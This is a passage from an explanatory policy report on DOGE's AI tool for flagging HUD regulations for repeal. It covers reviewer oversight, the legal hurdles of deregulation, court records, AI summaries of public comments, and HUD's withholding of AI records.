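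These results suggest that the design of the task matters at least as much as the reviewer's attitude to AI. The hypothetical tool described earlier flagged 375 of 1,000 sections, 105 of them wrongly. Reviewers who caught 90 percent of the wrong flags would let about 10 needed sections be removed, compared with about 50 if they caught only half.

### Fewer people to check

HUD was losing the staff it needed for this work. By June 2025, 39 percent of its Office of General Counsel had left since January, according to an internal report seen by Bloomberg and summarized in GlobeSt's *HUD's shrinking legal team exposes agency to greater fraud risks* (2025). The report projected that most of the legal managers in the field offices would be gone by the end of September, including half of the managing attorneys in Chicago, San Francisco and Seattle and all of the managers in Denver.

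About 2,300 HUD employees had accepted an offer to resign by mid-April. On April 18, staff in the public housing office received an email announcing that a DOGE team would use AI to analyze all of the office's regulations. HUD cut its workforce by 29 percent over the year, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. FedScoop describes one effect the auditors found, in which a local housing authority's new director could not get into HUD's payment system for three months because the authority struggled to find a HUD employee who could grant access. Knowledge of why a particular clause exists is at least as easy to lose when staff leave.

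After lawyers left across the government, it had about 37,000 civilian attorneys by March 2026, 17 percent fewer than before, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026). The Justice Department lost a fifth of its lawyers, and HUD lost an even larger share.

These staff losses also slowed deregulation. One person involved told the Post that agencies needed "staff and time" to write the repeal notices and had neither. The shortage made DOGE's drafting software more attractive, but it also left fewer experienced people to find mistakes in the drafts. More AI can ease the drafting shortage without helping much to find those mistakes.

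### Who makes the decisions

DOGE's answer to all of this was that policy and legal teams "make all the decisions", a phrase its slides repeated. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* also stresses this point. The plan backed this up by letting program staff reverse any recommendation, and DOGE planned for lawyers to rewrite the drafts before OIRA saw them. Explaining in four sentences why a rule exists takes a few minutes, and if staff can't do it, the rule may be one that should go. Employees could also push back. According to the Post, agency staff had frequently rebuffed DOGE's earlier attempts to take a larger role in deregulation.

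DOGE expected agencies to reverse some of the software's findings. Its slides divided federal regulations into 50 percent that no law requires, 38 percent that a law requires, and 12 percent that no law requires but the agency needs. On those figures, agencies would keep about one in five of the sections that the software marked as not required. For HUD's 1,083 sections, that would mean about 670 findings of "not required" and 130 reversals, each with a written justification.

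The defence would be stronger if the instructions had been neutral. A check works best when the checker is likely to catch the tool's likely errors. If the prompts pushed the model toward deletion, as a source familiar with the released documents feared, the form pushed reviewers the same way. Employees also had to put an email address beside each decision while the department was shedding staff and the White House was tracking how fast agencies cut rules. "The White House wants us higher on the leader board," one official told the Post. A cautious employee might well have decided not to defend a doubtful clause.

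Builders of such tools may also rely too much on staff review. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who worked for DOGE, wrote a program that flagged Department of Veterans Affairs contracts as "munchable". He acknowledged its flaws to ProPublica, attributing them partly to lack of time, and stressed that others would vet his list before anyone made a final decision. At HUD, meanwhile, DOGE told reviewers that the software had completed all the research. Builders and reviewers could therefore each reasonably assume that the other had done the careful work.

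In May 2026, federal judge Colleen McMahon blocked DOGE's termination of about $100 million in humanities funding and criticized how its staff had used ChatGPT in choosing which grants to cut, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026). Because the case concerned grants, and McMahon also found that DOGE had no authority to direct the cuts, it does not settle how courts would treat a repeal that HUD's own staff had approved.

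Virginia's process was looser and, in one respect, safer. A requirement stayed in force unless an agency chose to act on the AI agents' report, and the state required a cost-benefit analysis to justify a change. But agencies could keep rubber-stamping their existing rules. To encourage more thorough analysis, Youngkin's 2025 order also required agencies to use AI in their four-year reviews. Agencies can still ignore a good suggestion without giving a reason, and Virginia has not published how many suggestions they turned down or why.

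Weak checking therefore long predates the software, since reviewers were already approving rules without much thought. HUD has added a default of repeal and more work for anyone who resists it. A later review can still find an unnecessary rule that was carelessly approved, but an agency may need a whole new rulemaking to restore a protection that was carelessly deleted.

### Better checks

Agencies could correct the old bias without adopting the opposite one. The simplest step is to ask for the same explanation whichever way a reviewer decides, and to allow "not sure" as an answer, which would send the section to a specialist. Agencies could reasonably ask for a fuller explanation of deletions, because they will have to defend those in public anyway. A second person should also check some of the deletions that the first reviewer and the tool agree on.

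An agency also needs to know how often the tool makes errors and how often its reviewers miss them. It could measure both by having other lawyers judge a sample of sections before they see anyone's answers. DOGE's figures imply that researching a section by hand takes six hours, so a sample of 100 sections would take 600 hours, about 9 percent of the time needed to research all 1,083. The agency could also add to the spreadsheet a few sections that its lawyers already know a statute requires, falsely mark them "no," and count how many the reviewers correct. It would have to remove these sections before anyone drafted a repeal.

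HUD could learn from its existing spreadsheets without running a new experiment. If staff filled them in as instructed, they record every agreement and reversal, along with the reasons. If staff reversed far fewer than one in five recommendations, that would suggest that reviewers deferred to the software more than DOGE had expected, or that the tool flagged fewer useful rules for deletion. A lawyer could tell which by rereading a few dozen of the agreed deletions. HUD has not published the completed spreadsheets. According to Harper's *HUD invents an AI FOIA privilege to hide housing policy*, when requesters sought records on HUD's use of AI, the agency claimed an "AI privilege" that does not exist in the Freedom of Information Act.

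## From recommendation to lasting change in the law

A rule stays binding after staff agree to delete it. To remove it, the agency has to choose a legal procedure, clear the draft with the White House, and be ready to defend its reasons in court. Much of the deregulation attempted in Trump's first term, before agencies had language models to draft the paperwork, failed in court.

### Ways to remove a rule

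The ordinary way to repeal a rule is notice and comment. The faster routes are either easier to challenge or achieve less.

| Route | What the agency has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and comment | Publish a proposal, answer the significant comments and give reasons | Often takes a year or more |
| Direct final rule | Publish the repeal and wait for objections | The agency normally withdraws it if someone objects seriously |
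| Good-cause exception | Show that public comment is impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest | Courts read the exception narrowly |
| Withdrawing guidance | Usually just announce it | Removes no binding rule, and a successor can reissue the guidance |
| Asking a court to strike the rule down | Stop defending a rule that opponents have challenged | Judges may uphold the rule anyway |
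| Act of Congress | Win a vote in both chambers | Congress passes few laws |

SweetREX drafts documents for the first two routes. A direct final rule suits an obsolete citation or a program that has ended, because nobody is likely to object, but agencies have used it for bigger changes. Dobkin and colleagues report that in July 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used one to extend the period for which an approved reactor design counts as meeting federal safety requirements from 15 years to 40. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission used another to put expiry dates on 53 of its regulations, a small version of the SUNSET rule that HHS withdrew. Those regulations would lapse after a year unless the commission decided to keep them.

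The White House has encouraged these shortcuts. As Dobkin and colleagues recount, an April 2025 presidential memorandum argued that, after recent Supreme Court decisions, agencies could drop some rules immediately, without a comment period. HHS ended a decades-old policy of voluntarily taking comments on rules about grants, benefits and contracts. For deregulatory actions that come with a factual record, OIRA cut its review limit from 120 days to 28. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, worried that this would reduce "analytical rigor, interagency coordination, and accountability". Agencies sent OIRA more than 1,300 proposals in 2025, according to Fox News. A reviewer with four weeks is less likely to notice that another agency relies on the rule.

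The administration has also tried to have courts remove rules. King (2026), in *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*, reports that in June 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected arguments from industry groups and Republican-led states that the EPA lacked the power to issue a Biden-era limit on soot. If the EPA still wants to weaken the limit, it will have to justify the change in a rulemaking.

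### The seat belt case

The courts' demand for reasons goes back mainly to a 1983 Supreme Court decision, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. In 1977 the Department of Transportation had ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, which work without any action by the driver. It estimated that they would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under Reagan, NHTSA dropped the requirement before it took effect, explaining that most carmakers planned to install automatic belts that owners could detach, so the rule might do little good.

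The Court found this explanation inadequate. If detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA could have required airbags, and it had not explained why it didn't consider doing so. The justices also held that an agency repealing a rule must justify the change, much as it must justify a new rule. In 1984 the department issued a new version of the requirement.

Under *State Farm*, a decision is unlawful as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to be a matter of expert judgment. In a 2009 case, the Court added that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one, but it must give good reasons, and a fuller explanation when it sets aside facts on which it based the earlier policy. Judges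 consider only the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so its lawyers can't supply better ones later.

An agency that has studied its rule can meet this standard fairly easily. It is harder to meet with a tool like SweetREX, which does not use the preambles, where agencies usually set out a rule's expected benefits. In 2017 the Bureau of Land Management postponed a rule's compliance dates after counting the costs to industry but not the benefits that would be lost through the delay. A federal judge in California held that it had ignored an "important aspect" of the problem. An AI-drafted repeal would have the same defect unless someone went back to the preamble and added the benefits.

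### How deregulation has fared in court

The best record of the first Trump administration's court cases is *Tired of Winning* (Davis Noll 2021), by a lawyer at New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity, which opposed some of the rollbacks. The paper follows 278 challenges to the administration's regulations, guidance and memoranda until a court ruled or the agency backed down. The government won 65 of the 278 (23 percent), including 13 of the 79 about deregulation (16 percent). Earlier studies had found that agencies win about 70 percent of the time.

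The comparison with 70 percent is imperfect. Davis Noll counted a case as a loss if the agency withdrew its action after someone sued, as the Department of Energy did in 2017 with a delay to efficiency standards for ceiling fans. Earlier researchers worked from databases of court decisions, so they could not count such cases. Excluding those cases raises the win rate only to 26 percent. She left out independent agencies, challenges to executive orders that took effect on their own, and suits that courts dismissed without deciding whether the agency had obeyed the law. Including the dismissals would have made the government's record look better, because a policy survives when its challenger has no right to sue.

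The government won only 45 percent of its cases before judges appointed by Republican presidents, while earlier studies found that agencies won about 70 percent or more before judges from the president's party. Liberal judges, whom the administration's supporters blamed, therefore do not explain the losses on their own. Supporters also expected the government to win on appeal. By March 2021 it had appealed 38 percent of its lower-court losses and won 12 percent of those appeals, with almost half still undecided. The win rate was 25 percent in the spring of 2019 and 23 percent at the end of the term, so inexperience does not explain much of the losses either.

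Agencies most often lost because they had gone beyond their statutes. Other agencies lost because they skipped public comment or ignored the benefits they were giving up. Rules that only delayed an earlier rule did worst, with a win rate of 6 percent. Many of these were rushed out early in the term, so anyone who plans to repeal rules in bulk may face similar losses.

The four-fifths failure rate applies only to deregulation that was challenged in court. Agencies took 538 deregulatory actions in those four years by the official count, and only 79 court cases about deregulation reached a result. The two figures cover somewhat different things, but most of the cuts evidently never came before a judge. Opponents sue over rules that matter to them, so a tool that finds thousands of trivial deletions could have an excellent record in court while changing very little.

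Counts of court cases from Trump's second term mix challenges to regulatory repeals with many cases on matters such as immigration or canceled grants, which a review of old regulations would not touch. *In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals* (Bayles, 2026) summarizes a review of more than 400 lawsuits on all subjects. A New York Times analysis described in the ABA Journal's *Trump’s appellate judge appointees have voted overwhelmingly in his favor* covered more than 500 orders from 2025. Democracy Forward, which brings many of these suits, counted over 620 in *How Pro-Democracy Litigation Against the Lawlessness of the Trump-Vance Administration is Working* (2026) and reports that the government loses far more orders than it wins.

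A summary in Ground News' *Federal Bureaucrats and ‘Arbitrary’ Regulations* lists six wins and five losses for the administration in 14 environmental policy rulings by November 2025. Such early tallies can mislead. For instance, Inside Climate News' *Trump 2.0 Environmental Case Scorecard* includes rulings on whether to pause a policy while the case continues, as well as disputes over grants and government websites.

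| Source | Cases counted | Result for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier studies | Challenges to agency actions over several decades, mostly in higher courts | Won about 70% |
| Davis Noll | 278 challenges to first-term agency policies | Won 23% |
| Davis Noll | The 79 of these about deregulation | Won 16% |
| Bayles | Over 400 lawsuits in the second term's first year | Lost nearly twice as often as it won, but did better on appeal |
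| ABA Journal | Appeals court rulings in 2025 | Won about half |
| Ground News | 14 environmental rulings by November 2025 | 6 wins, 5 losses |
| Dobkin and colleagues | Early disputes over statutes since *Loper Bright* | Won about 50%, against 70% before |

The administration may have more success defending repeals in court this time, since Trump's appointees now hold 28 percent of federal judgeships. In 2025, his appointees on the appeals courts voted 133 times to let his policies take effect and 12 times against. But the White House has encouraged agencies to justify repeals with legal arguments instead of economic analysis, and since *Loper Bright* judges no longer defer to the government on legal arguments.

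The Supreme Court could also change what happens when an agency loses in court. In October 2026 the administration asked the justices to decide whether the Administrative Procedure Act lets judges cancel an agency rule for everyone, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If the Act doesn't allow this, an unlawful repeal might remain in force for everybody except the people who sued.

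### Half of federal rules by January 2026

DOGE planned to eliminate about 100,000 of 200,000 regulations by January 2026. OIRA's *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192* lists 646 deregulatory actions in the administration's first eight months, of which 218 deleted or changed part of the Code of Federal Regulations. The GW Regulatory Studies Center points out that the other 428 were guidance documents, policies and similar items.

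One action can remove many sections, the unit that DOGE seems to have counted. If each of the 218 actions had deleted five sections, the average that HHS once assumed for a rulemaking, they would have removed about 1,100. At the same pace, the total would have reached roughly 1,600 by January, less than 1 percent of the Code. To reach 100,000, the 218 actions would have had to delete about 460 sections each, and some only modified the text.

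The White House called the same year the best for deregulation in history. The claim is defensible by the White House's own measure, the ratio of repeals to significant new rules. But Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (2026) found that, as of March 18, 2026, at least 17 of the deregulatory actions were economically significant, meaning OIRA expected them to affect the economy by at least $100 million. Most of the rest were minor and affected only small groups of people or companies.

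The American Action Forum's *2025* (2026) also attributes most of the net savings for calendar year 2025 to two actions. It puts the total at $129.7 billion, a record in its data. The official figure of $211.8 billion includes $25.4 billion from letting airport passengers keep their shoes on at security. According to its *Week in Regulation*, the American Action Forum could not find out how the government had calculated the $25.4 billion. Travelers may well value the change, but software was not needed to identify it.

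Larger repeals came in 2026. The EPA withdrew its endangerment finding, the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health, which was the basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. It claimed this would save more than $1.3 trillion. Agencies also relaxed limits on industrial chemicals such as ethylene oxide and exempted oil drillers in the Gulf from species protections, according to Law360's *Top Enviro Policy Developments From The First Half Of 2026* (2026). In July the administration published a plan that targets 702 rules, with projected savings of $1.5 trillion (Revell, *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations in push to save*, 2026). In November the law professor Dan Farber called the EPA's claimed savings from its main repeals a house of cards (*Phantom Deregulatory Savings*, 2026).

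Even if agencies complete all 702, they will be far short of half of the Code. The largest items were also already well known. Opponents of the endangerment finding had attacked it for more than 15 years, so finding it did not require a tool that reads every section.

None of these repeals can be traced to SweetREX. FedScoop could not establish that HUD had rescinded anything on the tool's advice. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* repeats the claim that SweetREX wrote all the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but that claim comes from DOGE's own slides. The clearest link between AI and canceled text is at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* reports that the department's records confirm it used AI to repeal guidance documents. Guidance usually needs no rulemaking, so the slow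 legal steps did not apply.

The tool's part of the work at HUD took weeks. Procedural requirements and the duty to give reasons, which had also limited earlier reviews, delayed the rest. Officials can draft a repeal faster with AI, but they still have to publish it, hear objections and win in court.

### Whether a model's reasons can be the agency's

The Center for Progressive Reform, which generally favors stronger regulation, argues that a language model makes the *State Farm* test harder to apply. Under that test, an agency may not rely on factors Congress ruled out. Nobody can fully see which factors affected a model's output, so an agency could rely on an improper one without knowing it. The problem is worse when a private company trained the model, as Google did with the one behind SweetREX, because the agency knows little about the training.

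This is a difficulty, but nobody can see inside an official's head either, so judges examine the published explanation and the evidence behind it. They rarely ask who wrote the first draft, and contractors and junior staff have long drafted rules for officials to sign. If HUD published a sound explanation for repealing a rule, and the signing official understood and accepted it, a court would have little reason to care that software had produced the wording.

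It would matter more if the explanation were not the official's real reason. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it found the reason contrived. A repeal drafted with SweetREX could face a similar challenge. If the only human contribution on file is a program employee's "agree", a challenger can argue that nobody at the agency had a reason for the repeal.

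DOGE's design let reviewers add their own reasons. The DOGE guide told reviewers who wanted a different change to explain it in a yellow cell "as you would to a co-worker", and the language model would include the explanation in the draft. This is a convenient way to get an expert's knowledge into a legal document, but the reviewer would then need to read the draft to check that the model had kept the meaning, especially if it had expanded one sentence into several paragraphs.

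Models have one advantage over officials here, because an agency can run the same section through a model again without one of its instructions and see whether the recommendation changes. If removing a sentence about the president's priorities changed many recommendations from "delete" to "keep", the agency would know that the sentence had influenced them, something it could never establish about a human reviewer. Outsiders could run the same test only if they had the prompts.

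The Department of Transportation plans to go further and use Google's Gemini to write rules. *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry's memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, which opposes AI at every stage of rulemaking, quotes the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, as saying "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ". Zerzan is right that judges don't require very good rules, but they do require the agency to have considered the main objections. A quick draft can read smoothly even if the agency hasn't considered them.

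The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which is sympathetic to the DOGE project, raises a related worry about invented facts and citations. Judges have withdrawn and corrected opinions containing such errors, but an agency usually has to defend its decision with the reasoning it published. The foundation thinks a court could strike down a repeal even over a small, easily fixed error. That may be too pessimistic, because courts are supposed to overlook mistakes that made no difference, though a false citation to the statute that supposedly permits the repeal would not be that kind of mistake.

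If an agency used the same prompt to write the legal reasoning for 300 repeals, one misreading of a statute could appear in all of them. If a court rejected that reading in one case, challengers could use the ruling against the other repeals. HHS had a similar problem with the SUNSET rule when it tried to justify thousands of expiry dates with one general reason.

### Machine summaries of public comments

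An agency doesn't have to agree with the comments it receives, but it has to consider them and answer the significant ones. It doesn't count them as votes, so it can answer a thousand copies of one letter once, but it may need to respond carefully to a single engineer who points out that a valve will fail without the rule.

Software is good at grouping the thousand letters, which saves a lot of tedious reading. The engineer's comment is harder to handle, because a model might group it under "safety concerns" and draft a reply to the group that never mentions the valve. An official who sees only the summary would not know that anything was missing, and the engineer would have a good legal case. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation asks whether a machine's summary, later reviewed by an employee, counts as the meaningful consideration that the law requires. Courts have not settled the question.

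Agencies could reduce the risk without much staff time by reading a random sample of a few hundred comments in full, listing the distinct arguments, and checking whether each one appears in the machine's summary. They could also read every long or technical comment, since these are usually a small share of the total.

Refusing to use software also carries risks. Skerry describes how Southern California's air pollution agency rejected a proposed rule on gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. Anyone can now produce comments at almost no cost, so agencies will need some automatic way to sort them. Using software to group similar comments is reasonable, but using it to draft the answers is riskier, because an official may then approve a response to an argument they haven't read.

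### HUD's "AI privilege"

Outsiders can judge these risks only if they can see how an agency used its tool. Democracy Forward has sent dozens of requests about AI to more than fifteen agencies and is still waiting for a meaningful response to most of them. In a January 2026 court filing, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, admitted that it had acknowledged one of the group's requests but had no further communication with the group before it sued (OPM 2026).

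WIRED's *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won't Say How* reported in July 2026 that HUD responded but withheld more than 100 documents on how DOGE's team used AI to pick regulations to change or eliminate. HUD cited Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects internal discussion before a decision, and applied it to prompts and what it called "deliberative AI input". According to Harper, HUD had no apparent Justice Department guidance or legal precedent for doing so. For some records, it also claimed the privilege that covers communications with the president.

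HUD's position makes some sense for the prompts an employee tries while working through a problem. Those are something like rough notes, and the exemption exists so that officials can think in private. But the instructions that SweetREX applied to every section worked more like a rulebook for the reviewers, and courts have long refused to let agencies use this exemption to hide the standards they actually apply. The withheld slide on the tool's "high threshold for compliance" is closer to the rulebook than to the rough notes.

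An agency might also have to explain its tool when someone challenges a repeal in court. Skerry quotes an analysis suggesting that the agency may need to show how the tool was designed and prompted, and how staff checked the results. Judges normally presume that officials did their work properly and don't look beyond the agency's record. That presumption has weakened. Goodman, Watt and colleagues (2026), in *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)*, collect cases since January 2025 in which the government's conduct gave courts reason to doubt it. Courts may therefore be less willing to trust an agency that withholds its prompts.

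Defenders of the tools can fairly answer that manual reviews left much less of a record. When a Virginia agency declared every rule necessary, it wrote no analysis that anyone could check. SweetREX's spreadsheet records an explanation and the reviewer's response for each section. If HUD put the spreadsheet in the public file for a repeal, readers would know more about that decision than they do about almost any earlier review. The argument is strong, but it depends on HUD publishing the spreadsheet, which HUD has chosen not to do.

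Agencies have always been able to give weak reasons for a repeal. The new problem is that an AI tool can write confident-sounding reasons for repealing a thousand sections in two weeks, following instructions that the public can't read.

### Pending bills

A 2022 law already requires agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, though HUD's list omits SweetREX. The main pending proposal on AI and old rules is H.R. 67, the Modernizing Retrospective Regulatory Review Act. According to Skerry, it would build AI into agencies' reviews, let agency heads order a review of any regulation, and add AI as a tool for handling mass comments. Public Citizen opposes the bill because it expects the reviews to weaken rules rather than strengthen them. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

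Public Citizen proposes instead that agencies disclose when and how they use AI in rulemaking, test the tools before deployment, and publish comparisons of the results with human work. A supporter of deregulation could accept most of these proposals, because comparisons with human reviewers would help good tools and disclosing methods early makes an agency less vulnerable in a lawsuit.

### Which cuts outlast a government

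The next administration can still undo a repeal that survives in court. Hot Air's *The unraveling of the Trump era* (2021) quoted an article that attributed the short life of many of Trump's first-term changes partly to his having served only one term. Several of his biggest rules were still in litigation when he left office, which made them easier to reverse, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Environmental Record Marked by Big Losses, Undecided Cases*. The Biden administration declined to appeal some of the court losses and asked courts to put other cases on hold.

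Opponents had 60 days to challenge the repeal of the endangerment finding, and more than three dozen states and local governments are doing so. E&E News' *Trump gutted climate rules in 2025* warned that rulings on the main climate repeals might not come in 2026. Trump's term ends in January 2029, which leaves time for a Supreme Court decision but little time to start again after a loss.

The legal grounds for a repeal also affect how long it lasts. If an agency drops a rule because it now weighs the costs differently, a later administration can reverse that judgment if it explains why. But if the Supreme Court agrees with the agency that the statute never allowed the rule, a later administration cannot restore it unless Congress changes the law. DOGE's emphasis on legal authority could therefore make repeals nearly permanent, but it is risky because courts do not defer to agencies on the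 legal question.

Small corrections also last, because nobody wants to reverse them. Biden's HHS withdrew the SUNSET rule but kept the citation fixes from the 2020 clean-up. Withdrawing guidance is probably the least durable change, since an agency can reissue guidance as easily as it dropped it. Of the 646 actions in 2025, 428 were guidance withdrawals or similar actions.

Virginia has begun to test this at the state level. Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, succeeded Youngkin as governor in January 2026. The requirements that agencies removed stay out of the state's code unless an agency restores them through rulemaking, and few will have the time or desire to do that for a forgotten manual. The building code is less settled because Virginia revises it every few years as new editions of the model code appear, and each revision reopens the argument about sprinklers and stairs.

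The Office of Regulatory Management and the AI pilot are easier to end. Youngkin set up both through executive orders, which a successor can quickly cancel, and Reeve Bull no longer runs the office. It isn't clear whether the new administration still uses the AI agents. Ohio's legislature, by contrast, wrote its 30 percent target into a statute, so a new governor could not drop it alone. The Virginia office's last proposal was that agencies complete the list of statutes behind each regulation. If that proposal is kept, it could be more useful to the next reviewer than the pilot, whichever party is in charge and whatever software they use.
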